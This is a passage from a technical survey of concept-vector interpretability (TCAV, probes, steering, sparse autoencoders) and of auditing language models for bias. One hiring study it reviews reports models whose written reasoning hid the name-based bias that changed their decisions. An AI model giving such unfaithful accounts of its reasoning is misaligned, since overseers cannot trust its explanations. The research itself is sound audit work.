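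In one version of the dataset, triangles could have any colour, but all red shapes were triangles. "Red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour isn't part of the class definition. Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading. The network recognised every striped triangle in the test set, so they consider it unlikely to have used colour. That argument is weak, because every red striped shape in this dataset was a triangle. The network could have used red as extra evidence for the class without making a mistake. Testing it on red striped squares would help to settle whether it did.

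An auditor would face the same uncertainty about the link between "female" and "apron". The class score might depend on whether the picture shows a woman, or the CAV for "female" might overlap with the network's direction for kitchens.

Kim and colleagues offer a partial remedy, the relative CAV, which separates one concept from related concepts instead of from random pictures. For stripes, for example, the comparison set can be dotted and meshed textures. The score then indicates whether stripes matter more than those textures, which is a narrower question than whether stripes matter.

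Changing the comparison set can also create new problems. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and built CAVs for signs that dermatologists use. The classifiers that produced the CAVs were only 50 to 65 percent accurate with random comparison pictures. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent with pictures in which an expert had marked the sign as absent. But the CAVs for opposite signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often more similar to each other than to any other CAV, probably because both used the same comparison pictures. Many of the resulting TCAV scores looked sensible, because they agreed across layers and were high for irregular signs in malignant moles, but Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs could support meaningful scores.

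A CAV can also encode where the concept appears in the example pictures. Activations in a convolutional layer correspond to positions in the picture, so the CAV has a separate part for each position, and the length of that part shows how much the position contributes. In a CAV built from pictures with stripes only on the left, the parts for the right side were close to zero. Nicolson and colleagues used such vectors to show that a network was sensitive to position. For the class "striped triangles on the left", stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while stripes on the right often scored no differently from random CAVs.

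In the melanoma network, the CAV for dark picture borders mostly represented the top border. Randomly flipping the example pictures made the classifier more accurate, but the vector still represented the borders unevenly. For text, the equivalent precaution would be to vary where the concept appears in the examples.

### Layers that disagree

An analyst who builds a CAV at several layers gets several scores, and they may contradict each other. Nicolson and colleagues define two CAVs as consistent if adding each one to the activations at its own layer has the same effect on the rest of the network. Let $f$ be the part of the network between the two layers. The vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are then consistent if, for every input with activation $a$ at the earlier layer,

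$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

They prove that, for a differentiable function, this is possible only if $f$ has the form

$$f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b$$

where $M$ is a nonzero matrix, $b$ is a constant vector, and $g$ is a function that repeats whenever the activation moves by $v_1$. The common activation function max(0, *a*) shows why most networks fail this condition. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 changes nothing. No single $v_2$ can match both effects.

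A function that doesn't change at all along $v_1$ also counts as repeating, so the condition is less unusual than it sounds. A transformer would nearly meet it if the layers in between carried the concept along in the residual stream without responding to it. But exact consistency for every input is a very strict standard, and two layers can fail it even when their TCAV scores agree.

The contradictory scores are therefore more worrying than the proof. In a small network trained on Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the classifier at each layer recognised shape concepts with more than 93 percent accuracy. The negative result is more believable because the class requires a square, but someone auditing a real model would have no such definition to check the scores against. In ResNet-50,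 a common image network, stripes had a positive influence on the classes "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer, while earlier layers showed no sensitivity to them. In the melanoma network, a ruler in the picture made a malignant classification more likely at one layer and less likely at another.

To measure how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues checked which side of the random CAVs' average each layer's score fell on. Their measure is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for a selection of classes and concepts on ResNet-50. The layers split evenly in only 5.5 and 2.1 percent of cases, respectively. But in 23 percent of cases on Elements and 14 percent on ResNet-50, the measure was 0.5 or lower, so at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, since each may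 represent a different version of the concept.

*E-TCAV* reports that scores in the final block of a network agree strongly with those at the penultimate layer, so it saves time by using that layer as a substitute for the others. The speedup grows with the size of the network and the number of inputs. An auditor who tests only this layer will miss disagreements with earlier blocks, such as the one about tigers, and may not learn where a bias enters the computation.

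*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove the disagreement by merging the CAVs from all layers into one global vector. The method first compresses each layer's CAV to a common size, then trains a network to bring CAVs for the same concept closer together. An attention-based network combines them into the global vector, and a decoder for each layer turns that vector back into a CAV for that layer. The analyst then computes ordinary TCAV scores with the new CAVs.

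The scores vary much less between layers. For the class "zebra", the averages over layers were as follows, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Concept | GoogLeNet, before | GoogLeNet, after | ResNet50V2, before | ResNet50V2, after | MobileNetV2, before | MobileNetV2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.78 (0.19) | 0.70 (0.04) | 0.59 (0.07) | 0.60 (0.05) | 0.60 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.02) |
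| Zigzagged | 0.65 (0.23) | 0.50 (0.03) | 0.58 (0.05) | 0.60 (0.05) | 0.62 (0.10) | 0.63 (0.03) |
| Dotted | 0.46 (0.22) | 0.37 (0.02) | 0.47 (0.06) | 0.48 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.13) | 0.41 (0.02) |

The smaller standard deviations are not evidence that the new scores are more accurate, because the training loss includes the variance of the TCAV scores across layers as a term to minimise. Another term keeps the new CAVs close to the old ones, but it has only a third of the weight. A method that gave every concept a score of 0.5 at every layer would have no variance. If a concept does affect the output differently at different layers, forcing the scores to agree hides the difference. Scores can also agree across layers when the CAVs behind them are doubtful, as they did in the melanoma network.

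The averages give only limited support to He and colleagues' claim that irrelevant concepts no longer get inflated scores. On GoogLeNet, the gap between "striped" and "zigzagged" widened. On ResNet50V2, the two concepts were level after the merger, and on MobileNetV2, "zigzagged" still scored slightly higher.

He and colleagues also tested how well the global vector resists manipulation. They altered the pictures of dots to move their activations at one layer of GoogLeNet closer to those of stripes. At that layer, the ordinary TCAV score of "dotted" for zebras rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the score from the global vector rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all layers, the ordinary score rose from 0.46 to 0.75 and the global one from 0.37 to 0.53. The global vector is harder to manipulate through a single layer, but this doesn't show that the original score was right. Tests on Elements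 or on the pictures with captions, where the experimenter knows which concepts the network should depend on, would be more informative.

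## Using concept vectors on a model that writes text

A model that writes text has no class for TCAV to test. To use a concept vector, an analyst has to choose an output score, a layer, which tokens' activations to move, and how to combine the results for many generated tokens, and any of these choices can reverse the conclusion.

### Choices in a politeness test

Suppose a customer asks for a refund, and the model writes, "Thank you for writing to us. We cannot refund this ticket. Please contact the airline." An analyst has a CAV for politeness and wants to know how the reply depends on it.

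The output score could be the log-probability of the reply, but this only measures whether moving along the CAV makes that exact wording more likely. A politer model might start the second sentence with "Unfortunately", which would make the original reply less likely. The logit difference between "Please" and "Contact" at the start of the third sentence avoids this problem but covers only one word. A separate classifier could rate the politeness of the whole reply, but picking tokens is a discrete step, so the rating has no gradient with respect to the activations. The analyst would have to move the activations a set distance along the CAV and have the model write new replies.

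The conclusion also depends on how the sent
ences' sensitivities are combined. Suppose moving along the politeness CAV changes the log-probabilities of the reply's three sentences at rates of 1.5, −0.4 and −0.3. These add up to 0.8, so politeness seems to make the reply more likely. But only one of the three rates is positive, so a score that counts signs, as TCAV does, would suggest the opposite.

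For a generated token $t$ with score $s_t$, the sensitivity is

$$S_t = \sum_{j \in P} \nabla_{h_j} s_t \cdot v$$

where $v$ is the CAV, $h_j$ is the activation of token $j$ at the chosen layer, and $P$ is the set of tokens whose activations the analyst moves. A token can influence only later ones. Moving the last token of the prompt can therefore affect all three sentences, while moving the full stop after "ticket" can affect only the third.

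The effect of a position also depends on the layer. After the last layer, no attention carries information between tokens, so moving the last prompt token's activation there changes only the prediction of "Thank". The sensitivity of "Please" is therefore exactly zero, even if the same test at a middle layer would show a strong effect. The direction of an effect can also differ between layers, as Nicolson and colleagues found in image networks.

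### Reading a concept off the activations

Many researchers now skip the output score and measure how strongly a concept is present in the activations. They train a probe, a small classifier like the one that produces a CAV, and use it to score new text. They still have to choose which tokens to use. Suppose "Thank" scores 4 for politeness, "Please" scores 5, and the other 16 tokens of the reply score 0. The reply then scores 0 by its last token, 0.5 by the mean and 5 by the maximum. If the model had written only "Please contact the airline.", the mean would be 1, so the shorter reply would seem twice as polite.

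*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared these three options on sentences from company reports and news articles. The most accurate probe used the last token for environmental topics and the maximum for social and governance topics. For all four models and all three topics, the probes were more accurate than asking the same model whether the topic was present.

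They conclude that activations contain information that the model's answers do not show. But the probes were trained on labelled examples, while the models answered the question without any. A simple word-count classifier trained on the same kind of labels beat every model's own answer on social and governance topics. Part of the probes' advantage may therefore come from learning how the annotators applied the labels.

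Taking the maximum token score often works because only a few tokens carry a clear signal. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that many tokens in a passage labelled joyful scored no higher for joy than tokens in other texts, but a few, which they call SuperActivators, scored far higher. Their method marks a concept as present if any token's score exceeds a threshold set for that concept.

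On three text datasets, this gave F1 scores of 0.45 to 0.70, compared with 0.28 to 0.52 for averaging over tokens and 0.21 to 0.45 for using the last token. F1 scores account for both missed cases and false alarms. Lowering the threshold to include more than about the top 5 to 10 percent of the concept's tokens made detection worse.

Goldberg and colleagues trace the pattern to attention heads that both look for a concept and copy it. In a simplified version without noise, a token's concept score $s_i$ changes from one layer to the next by

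$$s_i^{(\ell+1)} = s_i^{(\ell)} + \lambda\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,s_j^{(\ell)}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(\gamma\, s_i^{(\ell)} s_j^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of copying and $\gamma$ is how strongly the head favours tokens with the concept. If eight of ten tokens score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, then with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ the scores after one layer are about 0.30, 1.57 and 2.97. The gap between the highest and middle scores has grown by 39 percent, and the gap between the middle and lowest scores by 27 percent. After enough layers, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences shrink again.

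These tests used finished texts and pictures. When a fixed threshold is applied while a model is still writing, every new token is another chance to exceed it, so a long reply is more likely to count as polite than a short one in the same tone.

### Steering with a concept vector

Steering adds a concept vector to the activations while the model writes, so its effect shows up in the text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call their version GCAV, for Generation with Concept Activation Vectors, in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*. An unrelated method by He and colleagues, also called GCAV, merges vectors from several layers.

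To build a toxicity vector, Zhang and colleagues collect prompts that lead to toxic text and prompts that lead to harmless text, often about 100 pairs. They then use logistic regression to train a CAV at each layer. One variant, GCAV-Output, keeps only the prompts that produced the intended kind of response.

The method then chooses a separate steering strength for each input. If the classifier gives an activation $e$ a probability of toxicity above the limit $p_0$, the method adds $\epsilon v$, with

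$$\epsilon = \frac{\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} - b - w\cdot e}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and constant. For example, let $w$ = (3, 4), $b$ = −2 and $e$ = (1, 1). The classifier's raw score is 5, which means a probability of 0.993. With a limit of 0.5, $\epsilon$ is −1, and the activation moves to (0.4, 0.2), where the raw score is exactly 0. An input with a raw score of 1 would need a shift of only −0.2.

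On the 1,000 most toxic prompts in the test, GCAV-Output reduced the average toxicity of Llama-2-7b-chat's responses from 0.181 to 0.088. Instructing the model to avoid toxic text raised the average slightly, to 0.191. GCAV-Output had a much smaller effect on the base model, which has no chat training, reducing toxicity from 0.415 to 0.396. The other GCAV variant reduced it to 0.349.

In another test, the model had to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. On the chat model, GCAV-Output succeeded 55.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.8 percent for a prompt. On the base model, a competing method succeeded slightly more often (49.6 against 48.3 percent), although Zhang and colleagues write that their method consistently beat the others. The competing method's text was much less fluent.

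Zhang and colleagues also compared groups of layers. Steering worked best after the tenth layer and then became less effective, roughly matching the accuracy of the classifiers at those layers. Their method also outperformed an earlier steering method that adds a fixed amount of a vector built from pairs of prompts. The two methods differ in both the vector and the strength, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference explains the improvement.

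Some of their examples suggest that a vector can add a topic's vocabulary where it makes no sense. When they steered the model towards sports and asked how to make a bomb, it refused to explain how to make one "or any other dangerous sports equipment".

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can work on average but do the opposite of what the analyst intended on some inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this on 40 datasets of two-answer questions in which one answer showed a trait such as willingness to accept correction. Their steering vector was the average difference between the activations for the two answers. They added different multiples of it at the last token and measured how the logit difference between the answers changed.

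In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. If steering raises the logit difference by 3 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average is still a rise of 1, so an auditor who looks only at averages would conclude that steering works.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Some vectors worked better when the answer with the trait was labelled A, and others when it was labelled B, although both labels occurred equally often in the training data. The vectors usually still worked, but less well, when the researchers changed the prompt, and for some traits they failed.

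In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) followed up on 36 such datasets with one of the same models, Llama-2-7b-chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual training examples pointed in similar directions. For instance, the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) have the same average, (1, 0), as (1, 2) and (1, −2). The first two each have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with that average, but the second two have only 0.45, so the average describes the second pair poorly. An analyst can compute these similarities before steering.

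Both studies measured a model's choice between two answers. They are good evidence that a vector can fail on individual inputs, but they don't show how often this happens when a model writes a letter of several paragraphs.

### Sparse autoencoders and simpler vectors

A CAV requires someone to name the concept first. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, point out that methods with a fixed set of concepts may miss what the model has learned. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by learning a long list of directions, called features, without labels. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into feature strengths $z$, most of them zero, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions to produce a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

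$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$$

where $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is the number of active features and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one.

The features still need to be interpreted. Usually another language model describes each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. Feldhus and Kopf warn that these descriptions are often too broad and depend on the prompt and on the model that writes them.

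*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares these features with simpler vectors on two Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts. It measures detection as the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so chance is 0.5. For steering, a language model rates the generated text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

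| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA (trains a small set of extra weights) | not tested | 0.615 |

The probe's vector and the difference between averages detect concepts equally well, but the difference between averages is more than twice as good for steering. This fits Pahde and colleagues' argument that a classifier's vector separates the examples without showing what the concept adds to the activations. Using labelled texts to choose an autoencoder feature greatly improves detection but not steering. A vector's high accuracy in detecting politeness is therefore weak evidence that steering with it will make a reply more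 polite.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that autoencoder features steer much better with labels from people than with descriptions written by language models. They matched features to the tags users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. On several forums, the chosen features steered about as well as LoRA, although prompting was still better. Prompting also scored higher with these tags than with the original descriptions, so simpler concepts may explain some of the improvement.

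This improvement depends on tags that people have already written, so it doesn't extend to concepts nobody has named. For those, an auditor could use the features as suggestions and test each one by building a CAV from labelled examples. Jørgensen and Hansen also note that the list of features may be incomplete. Failing to find a feature for gender, for example, would not show that the model doesn't represent it.

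### Directions that change with depth

A vector from one layer may be wrong for another. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) studied 17 concepts in 29 models. At each layer, he used the difference between the average activations for two sets of examples as the concept direction. He then divided the layers into regions around points where the two sets were especially far apart. Between the first and last layers of a region, the concept direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.285. A vector taken from the first layer and added at the last would therefore have, on average, about 29 percent of its length along the last layer's concept direction.

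Estimation error explains little of this, because estimates from two separate halves of the examples had a similarity of about 0.97 at the same layer. But Henry measured that agreement where the concept was clearest, and estimates at the start of a region are probably noisier. The similarity also tends to be lower in regions that span more layers, so the average depends on where he drew the boundaries. Formality, the concept closest to politeness, was one of the two concepts that changed least, but its average was still well below 0.5.

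A low similarity doesn't mean that the earlier direction has disappeared, since it can remain in the residual stream while new ones join it.

Henry proposed taking the vector from the last layer of a region, where its direction has settled. He tested this by removing the vector at the next layer, or at the same layer if it was the model's last. In 69 percent of cases, this reduced the separation between the examples at the final layer more than removing the peak layer's vector at the peak. But his method never removes the vector earlier than the peak, and a later removal leaves the model fewer layers in which to restore the concept. Compared with other layers at a similar depth, the layer he used did better only 53 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, so there is no good evidence that the layer itself is special.

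The prompt can also change the direction. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) prompted models to lie or to be honest about true and false statements. The directions for factuality under the two prompts moved apart across the layers. A politeness vector built from prompts that ask for polite text may likewise fit ordinary customer messages poorly, so the auditor should test it on those messages.

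### A probe that detects the instruction

A probe trained on contrasting prompts can also learn a difference other than the intended one. In *CogBias* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues looked for directions that represent cognitive biases, such as relying on stereotypes in an ambiguous situation. In their first experiment, only the control prompts began with an instruction to think carefully and use objective facts. The probes were more than 99 percent accurate, but they had learned to detect the instruction.

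Huang and colleagues then gave both groups instructions with the same structure, one version encouraging the model to rely on the bias and the other discouraging it. For stereotypes, they told the model either that demographic information is a useful cue or that it does not reliably predict behaviour. The new probes averaged 97.8 percent accuracy, which they interpret as evidence that the model represents the biases.

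This redesign doesn't rule out the original problem. In the paper's examples for all four types of bias, the discouraging version contains "not reliably" and the encouraging version doesn't, so a probe could separate the two groups by detecting those words. For social bias in Llama, accuracy peaked at the second layer, where the probe is more likely to be detecting a simple difference in wording than a stereotype. A better test would use many paraphrases, with negation in both groups, and check the probe on prompts without any instruction.

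The steering results raise a similar doubt. Subtracting the learned directions reduced biased responses by 26 to 32 percent, but random directions also reduced them, and the learned ones did only 1.6 percent better. Directions for one type of bias worked almost as well on the others. Much of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model in general. In Qwen, steering against biases in judgement also lowered performance on other tasks by an average of 19 percentage points. A test of a politeness vector needs a comparison with random vectors of the same length.

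### Decoded, steerable or used

Probing and steering support different claims, and neither proves that a model used the concept in its original reply. Suppose a layer has two numbers per token, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The second is 1 if the customer was polite and 0 otherwise, and later layers calculate the logit for "Please" as

$$h_1 + \max(0,\ h_2 - 2)$$

A probe can decode the customer's politeness perfectly from $h_2$. Adding 5 to $h_2$ raises the logit by 4 for a polite customer and by 3 for a rude one, so steering works too. But in ordinary use the second term is always 0, so the customer's politeness has no effect on the word.

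*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a successful probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept, and that later layers may never use what it finds. Apparent evidence of planning calls for the same caution. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) warns that even if a probe can predict a later event from the middle of a story, the information may only be helping the model predict the current words.

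*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a model's activations into autoencoder features and ranks them twice, once by how closely they align with a probe's weights and once by how strongly they affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Many features that mattered to the probe had little influence on the model's answer, though a smaller group influenced both.

Testing whether the model used a concept means removing it from an ordinary run. If $u$ is a concept direction of length 1, the new activation is

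$$h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u$$

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test of this kind introduced by Elazar and colleagues. The test removes the directions found by a probe and measures the change in the model's performance. For the refund reply, the analyst would remove the politeness direction, have the model write new replies, and compare them with replies written after removing random directions.

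A test of whether a concept vector affects what a model writes has to measure the text. Henry calls his concept directions causal because removing them reduced the separation between examples at the final layer by an average of 66 percent, compared with less than 0.1 percent for random directions. This shows that later layers carried the concept forward, but not that removing the directions changed any word the model wrote.

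A removal test can also miss a concept that the model used. Henry found that no single layer accounted for a concept's whole signal, so the model may recover a removed concept from elsewhere. If an auditor removes one direction for gender and the letters stay the same, gender may still have influenced them through another direction or layer.

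## Finding biased decisions with token scores and concept directions

When a language model only has to answer yes or no, an auditor can check an explanation against the swap test. If swapping the group cue changes the probability of the answer a lot, a good explanation should give the cue a high score.

### Token scores and the swap test

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* applies this check to hate speech detection. The researchers used online comments that mention a race (Black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They left out comments with slurs, since a slur is a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic. They trained BERT and RoBERTa to classify the comments and prompted three generative models from the Llama and Qwen families to do the same.

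They define the individual unfairness of a prediction as

$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \Big|\,f(x) - \frac{1}{|G'|}\sum_{g' \in G'} f\big(x^{(g')}\big)\Big|$$

where $f$ is the probability of the label predicted for comment $x$, $G'$ is the set of other groups, and $x^{(g')}$ is the comment with the cue changed to group $g'$. If a comment about Muslims has a 0.80 probability of being toxic, and the versions about Christians and Jews have 0.60 and 0.70, its individual unfairness is 0.15.

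From each explanation, the researchers took the attribution score of the group cue, or the largest absolute score if a comment contained several cues. They correlated this score with individual unfairness, separately for each group and predicted label, and averaged the absolute values of the correlations. They tested 16 variants of 11 attribution methods. Some of the results for race in one of the two datasets are below.

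| Score of the group cue | BERT | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients, length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Plain gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input, length | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
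| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Scores based on length did better than those based on the mean for every method. The researchers attribute this to the fact that only scores based on the mean have to get the direction of each token's effect right. Individual unfairness also ignores direction, so dropping the sign loses no relevant information here.

They describe the best methods as strong detectors of bias, a description that fits BERT better than Qwen3. With a correlation of 0.32, the score accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation in unfairness between comments.

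Some of the agreement may also reflect how certain the model is. Because of softmax saturation, both the gradient of a probability and the effect of a swap tend to be small when the model is nearly certain of its answer. A high gradient score might therefore mean that the model is unsure about the comment, and that changing almost any word would have a large effect. Comparing the cue's score with that of an ordinary word in the same comment would help to distinguish the cue's influence from the model's uncertainty.

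A method's faithfulness was a poor predictor of how well it found bias. On Qwen3, the mean version of Integrated Gradients had better comprehensiveness than the length version (14.2 against 12.3), but its correlation with unfairness was far lower. The researchers point out that faithfulness tests mask words and cover every token, while the swap test replaces only the cue with another group's.

The scores identified unfair predictions much better than Qwen3's own account of its decisions did. The model answered yes for only 86 of 4,000 predictions when the researchers asked whether stereotypes had influenced it. Unfairness averaged 0.07 percentage points for those 86 and 2.59 for the rest. By comparison, the half of the predictions with the longest gradients on the cue averaged 5.02 points, and the other half averaged 0.09. Asking the model to name the five words that had influenced it most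 worked better than asking about stereotypes, but not as well as the scores. Unfairness averaged 3.55 points when its list included a group cue and 1.49 when it didn't.

Still, finding the cue's score requires the same list of group words as the swap test, and the swap test needs only one extra run for each group swapped in. An auditor who can swap the cue has little reason to estimate the result from a gradient. The scores are more useful for a cue without an obvious counterpart, such as "hijab", where they can at least help the auditor choose which comments to read first.

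### Choosing and training fairer models

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, cue scores did not work for choosing the fairest of several models. The paper ranked versions of each model by their average cue score on 200 to 500 comments, then compared this ranking with the versions' average unfairness on a separate test set. No attribution method consistently did as well as running the swap test on the first set of comments. For the generative models, the swap test ranked the versions perfectly, although there were few to rank because they differed only in their prompts. The attribution methods were worse than random ranking at picking the fairest version.

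The researchers suspect that debiasing a model changes how it distributes attribution, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. For example, a version with larger gradients for every word would have a higher cue score even if swapping the cue changed its answers less.

Cue scores were more useful in training. The researchers added a penalty on them to the ordinary training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

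Here $L_{\text{debias}}$ is the average score of the group cues and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. On BERT and RoBERTa, the penalty narrowed the gaps between groups in the share of toxic comments that the model missed, for race, gender and religion. It usually reduced accuracy only slightly, and penalising gradients for gender cues improved it. The researchers chose $\alpha$ for both fairness and accuracy, which may be why they had more success than an earlier study that tuned it for accuracy alone.

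One measure of fairness isn't enough. For example, training on copies of the comments with swapped cues, a common alternative, reduced BERT's average individual unfairness for race from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points, but widened the gap between the groups' false positive rates from 0.5 to 5.9 points.

Such a penalty can also hide a model's reliance on a cue, so the researchers tested whether the scores still detected bias after training. Occlusion and most of the length-based scores did, but attention scores became much less useful, especially in models trained with a penalty on attention. An auditor should therefore avoid relying on the method the developer used in training.

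The study leaves out models that reason before answering, because attribution then goes mainly to the reasoning steps and not to the comment.

### Hiring decisions with realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models for bias in deciding whom to interview. They gave the models real résumés for information technology jobs, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, female or male candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

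With short prompts, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page to the prompts. With the text from Meta, the gap between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, and reached 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points. The models consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even after the researchers deleted Meta's statements about diversity.

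Small changes to the prompt could remove the bias or bring it back. The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to write a short justification before deciding, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. For this second test, an older Claude model replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone.

The written reasoning never revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender when they searched it, and neither did GPT-4o when they had it review the text. They also found no mention of either in Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning for 63 résumés on which the model, in its reasoning mode, had changed its decision when the name changed. In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker on the same résumé. It called the government and military experience transferable in her case and counted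 it against him. An attribution map of such reasoning could correctly attribute "No" mostly to the words about military experience without showing why the model treated that experience differently.

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) supports the finding that prompts are an unreliable remedy. It measures how much more often a model picks an occupation when a sentence contains "he" than when it contains "she". Asking Llama 3 70B a direct question, instead of having it continue a text, reduced the average difference from 22 to 10 percentage points. But occupations tended to lean the same way in both settings, with a correlation of at least 0.94 across 40 occupations for all four models. None of the debiasing prompts tested worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

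### Editing the directions for race and gender

Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the activations of four open models with a method called affine concept editing. They first ran each model on artificial decision prompts about people of different groups. At each layer, they subtracted one group's average activation from the other's, divided each number by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction $u$ for race and another for gender. For each direction, the edit is

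$$h' = h - (h\cdot u - b)\,u, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_+\cdot u + r_-\cdot u)$$

where $h$ is the original activation and $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the two groups' averages. Suppose $u$ is (1, 0) and the averages along it are 3 for white candidates and 1 for Black candidates. The midpoint $b$ is 2, so an activation of (3.4, 5) becomes (2, 5). Removing the direction completely would give (0, 5), which is well outside the range between the two groups. In early trials, complete removal severely damaged the Gemma 3 models, which is one reason Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint.

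The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the résumé gave no name but listed membership of a college's alumni network. The unedited models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Directions built without reference to colleges still reduced this gap, which is good evidence that they represent more than particular names.

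The interview rates for two groups can be close even when some candidates would get a different decision under the other name. If changing the name turns five rejections into acceptances and five acceptances into rejections, the interview rate is the same under both names, although ten decisions changed. An auditor should count these reversals as well as compare the rates.

The edit also had side effects. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by less than half a point for Mistral Small and Gemma 2, by 1.1 points for the larger Gemma 3 model and by 3.7 for the smaller one. With realistic prompts, the smaller Gemma 3 model's average acceptance rate rose from 53.5 to 67.0 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain all of this 13.5-point rise. Even if the gaps for race and gender were both 12 points and added up,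 the most favoured group would be only 12 points above the average, so raising everyone to that group's rate would add only 12 points. The edit must also have made the model more lenient in general.

The result shows that the biased decisions depended on information along these directions, or on something that overlaps with them. It doesn't show where the bias arises, because the researchers edited every token's activation at every layer. If one layer inferred race from the name and a later layer used it to change the decision, editing every layer would close the gap wherever those two layers were. Karvonen and Marks also ran a small exploratory analysis of individual layers, but had too few models, and too many ways to run the analysis, to draw firm conclusions.

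### Comparing concept vectors without a test set

The hate speech and hiring studies both needed test cases with group cues to swap. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) proposes BiasLens, a method that works without such test cases. To look for gender bias about doctors, it compares the model's vector for "doctor" with its vectors for "male" and "female".

GPT-4o writes 150 short sentences about each concept, and BiasLens trains a CAV at every layer to separate them from random web text. It then steers the model with these CAVs on a single neutral prompt until each layer's classifier is at least 99.9 percent confident that the concept is present. A sparse autoencoder converts the final layer's activations before and after steering into features, and the normalised difference is the concept's vector, $C$. The bias score is

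$$\big|\cos(C_{\text{doctor}}, C_{\text{male}}) - \cos(C_{\text{doctor}}, C_{\text{female}})\big|$$

For example, similarities of 0.60 and 0.48 would give a score of 0.12. Swapping the two values would give the same score, so the score does not show which gender the model associates with doctors.

Gao and colleagues report that BiasLens agrees strongly with established bias measures, with rank correlations above 0.85, but only 4 of the 18 correlations in their main results are that high. The best known are those between BiasLens and differences in classification performance, which were 0.94 on both Gemma 2 models and 0.71 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, however, the correlation with another measure, the gap in true positive rates, was −0.94. Each correlation is based on six concepts, so 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbours, which would rarely happen by chance.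 A correlation of −0.94 is just as unlikely, and means that on Llama, BiasLens ranked the concepts in almost the opposite order to the gap in true positive rates.

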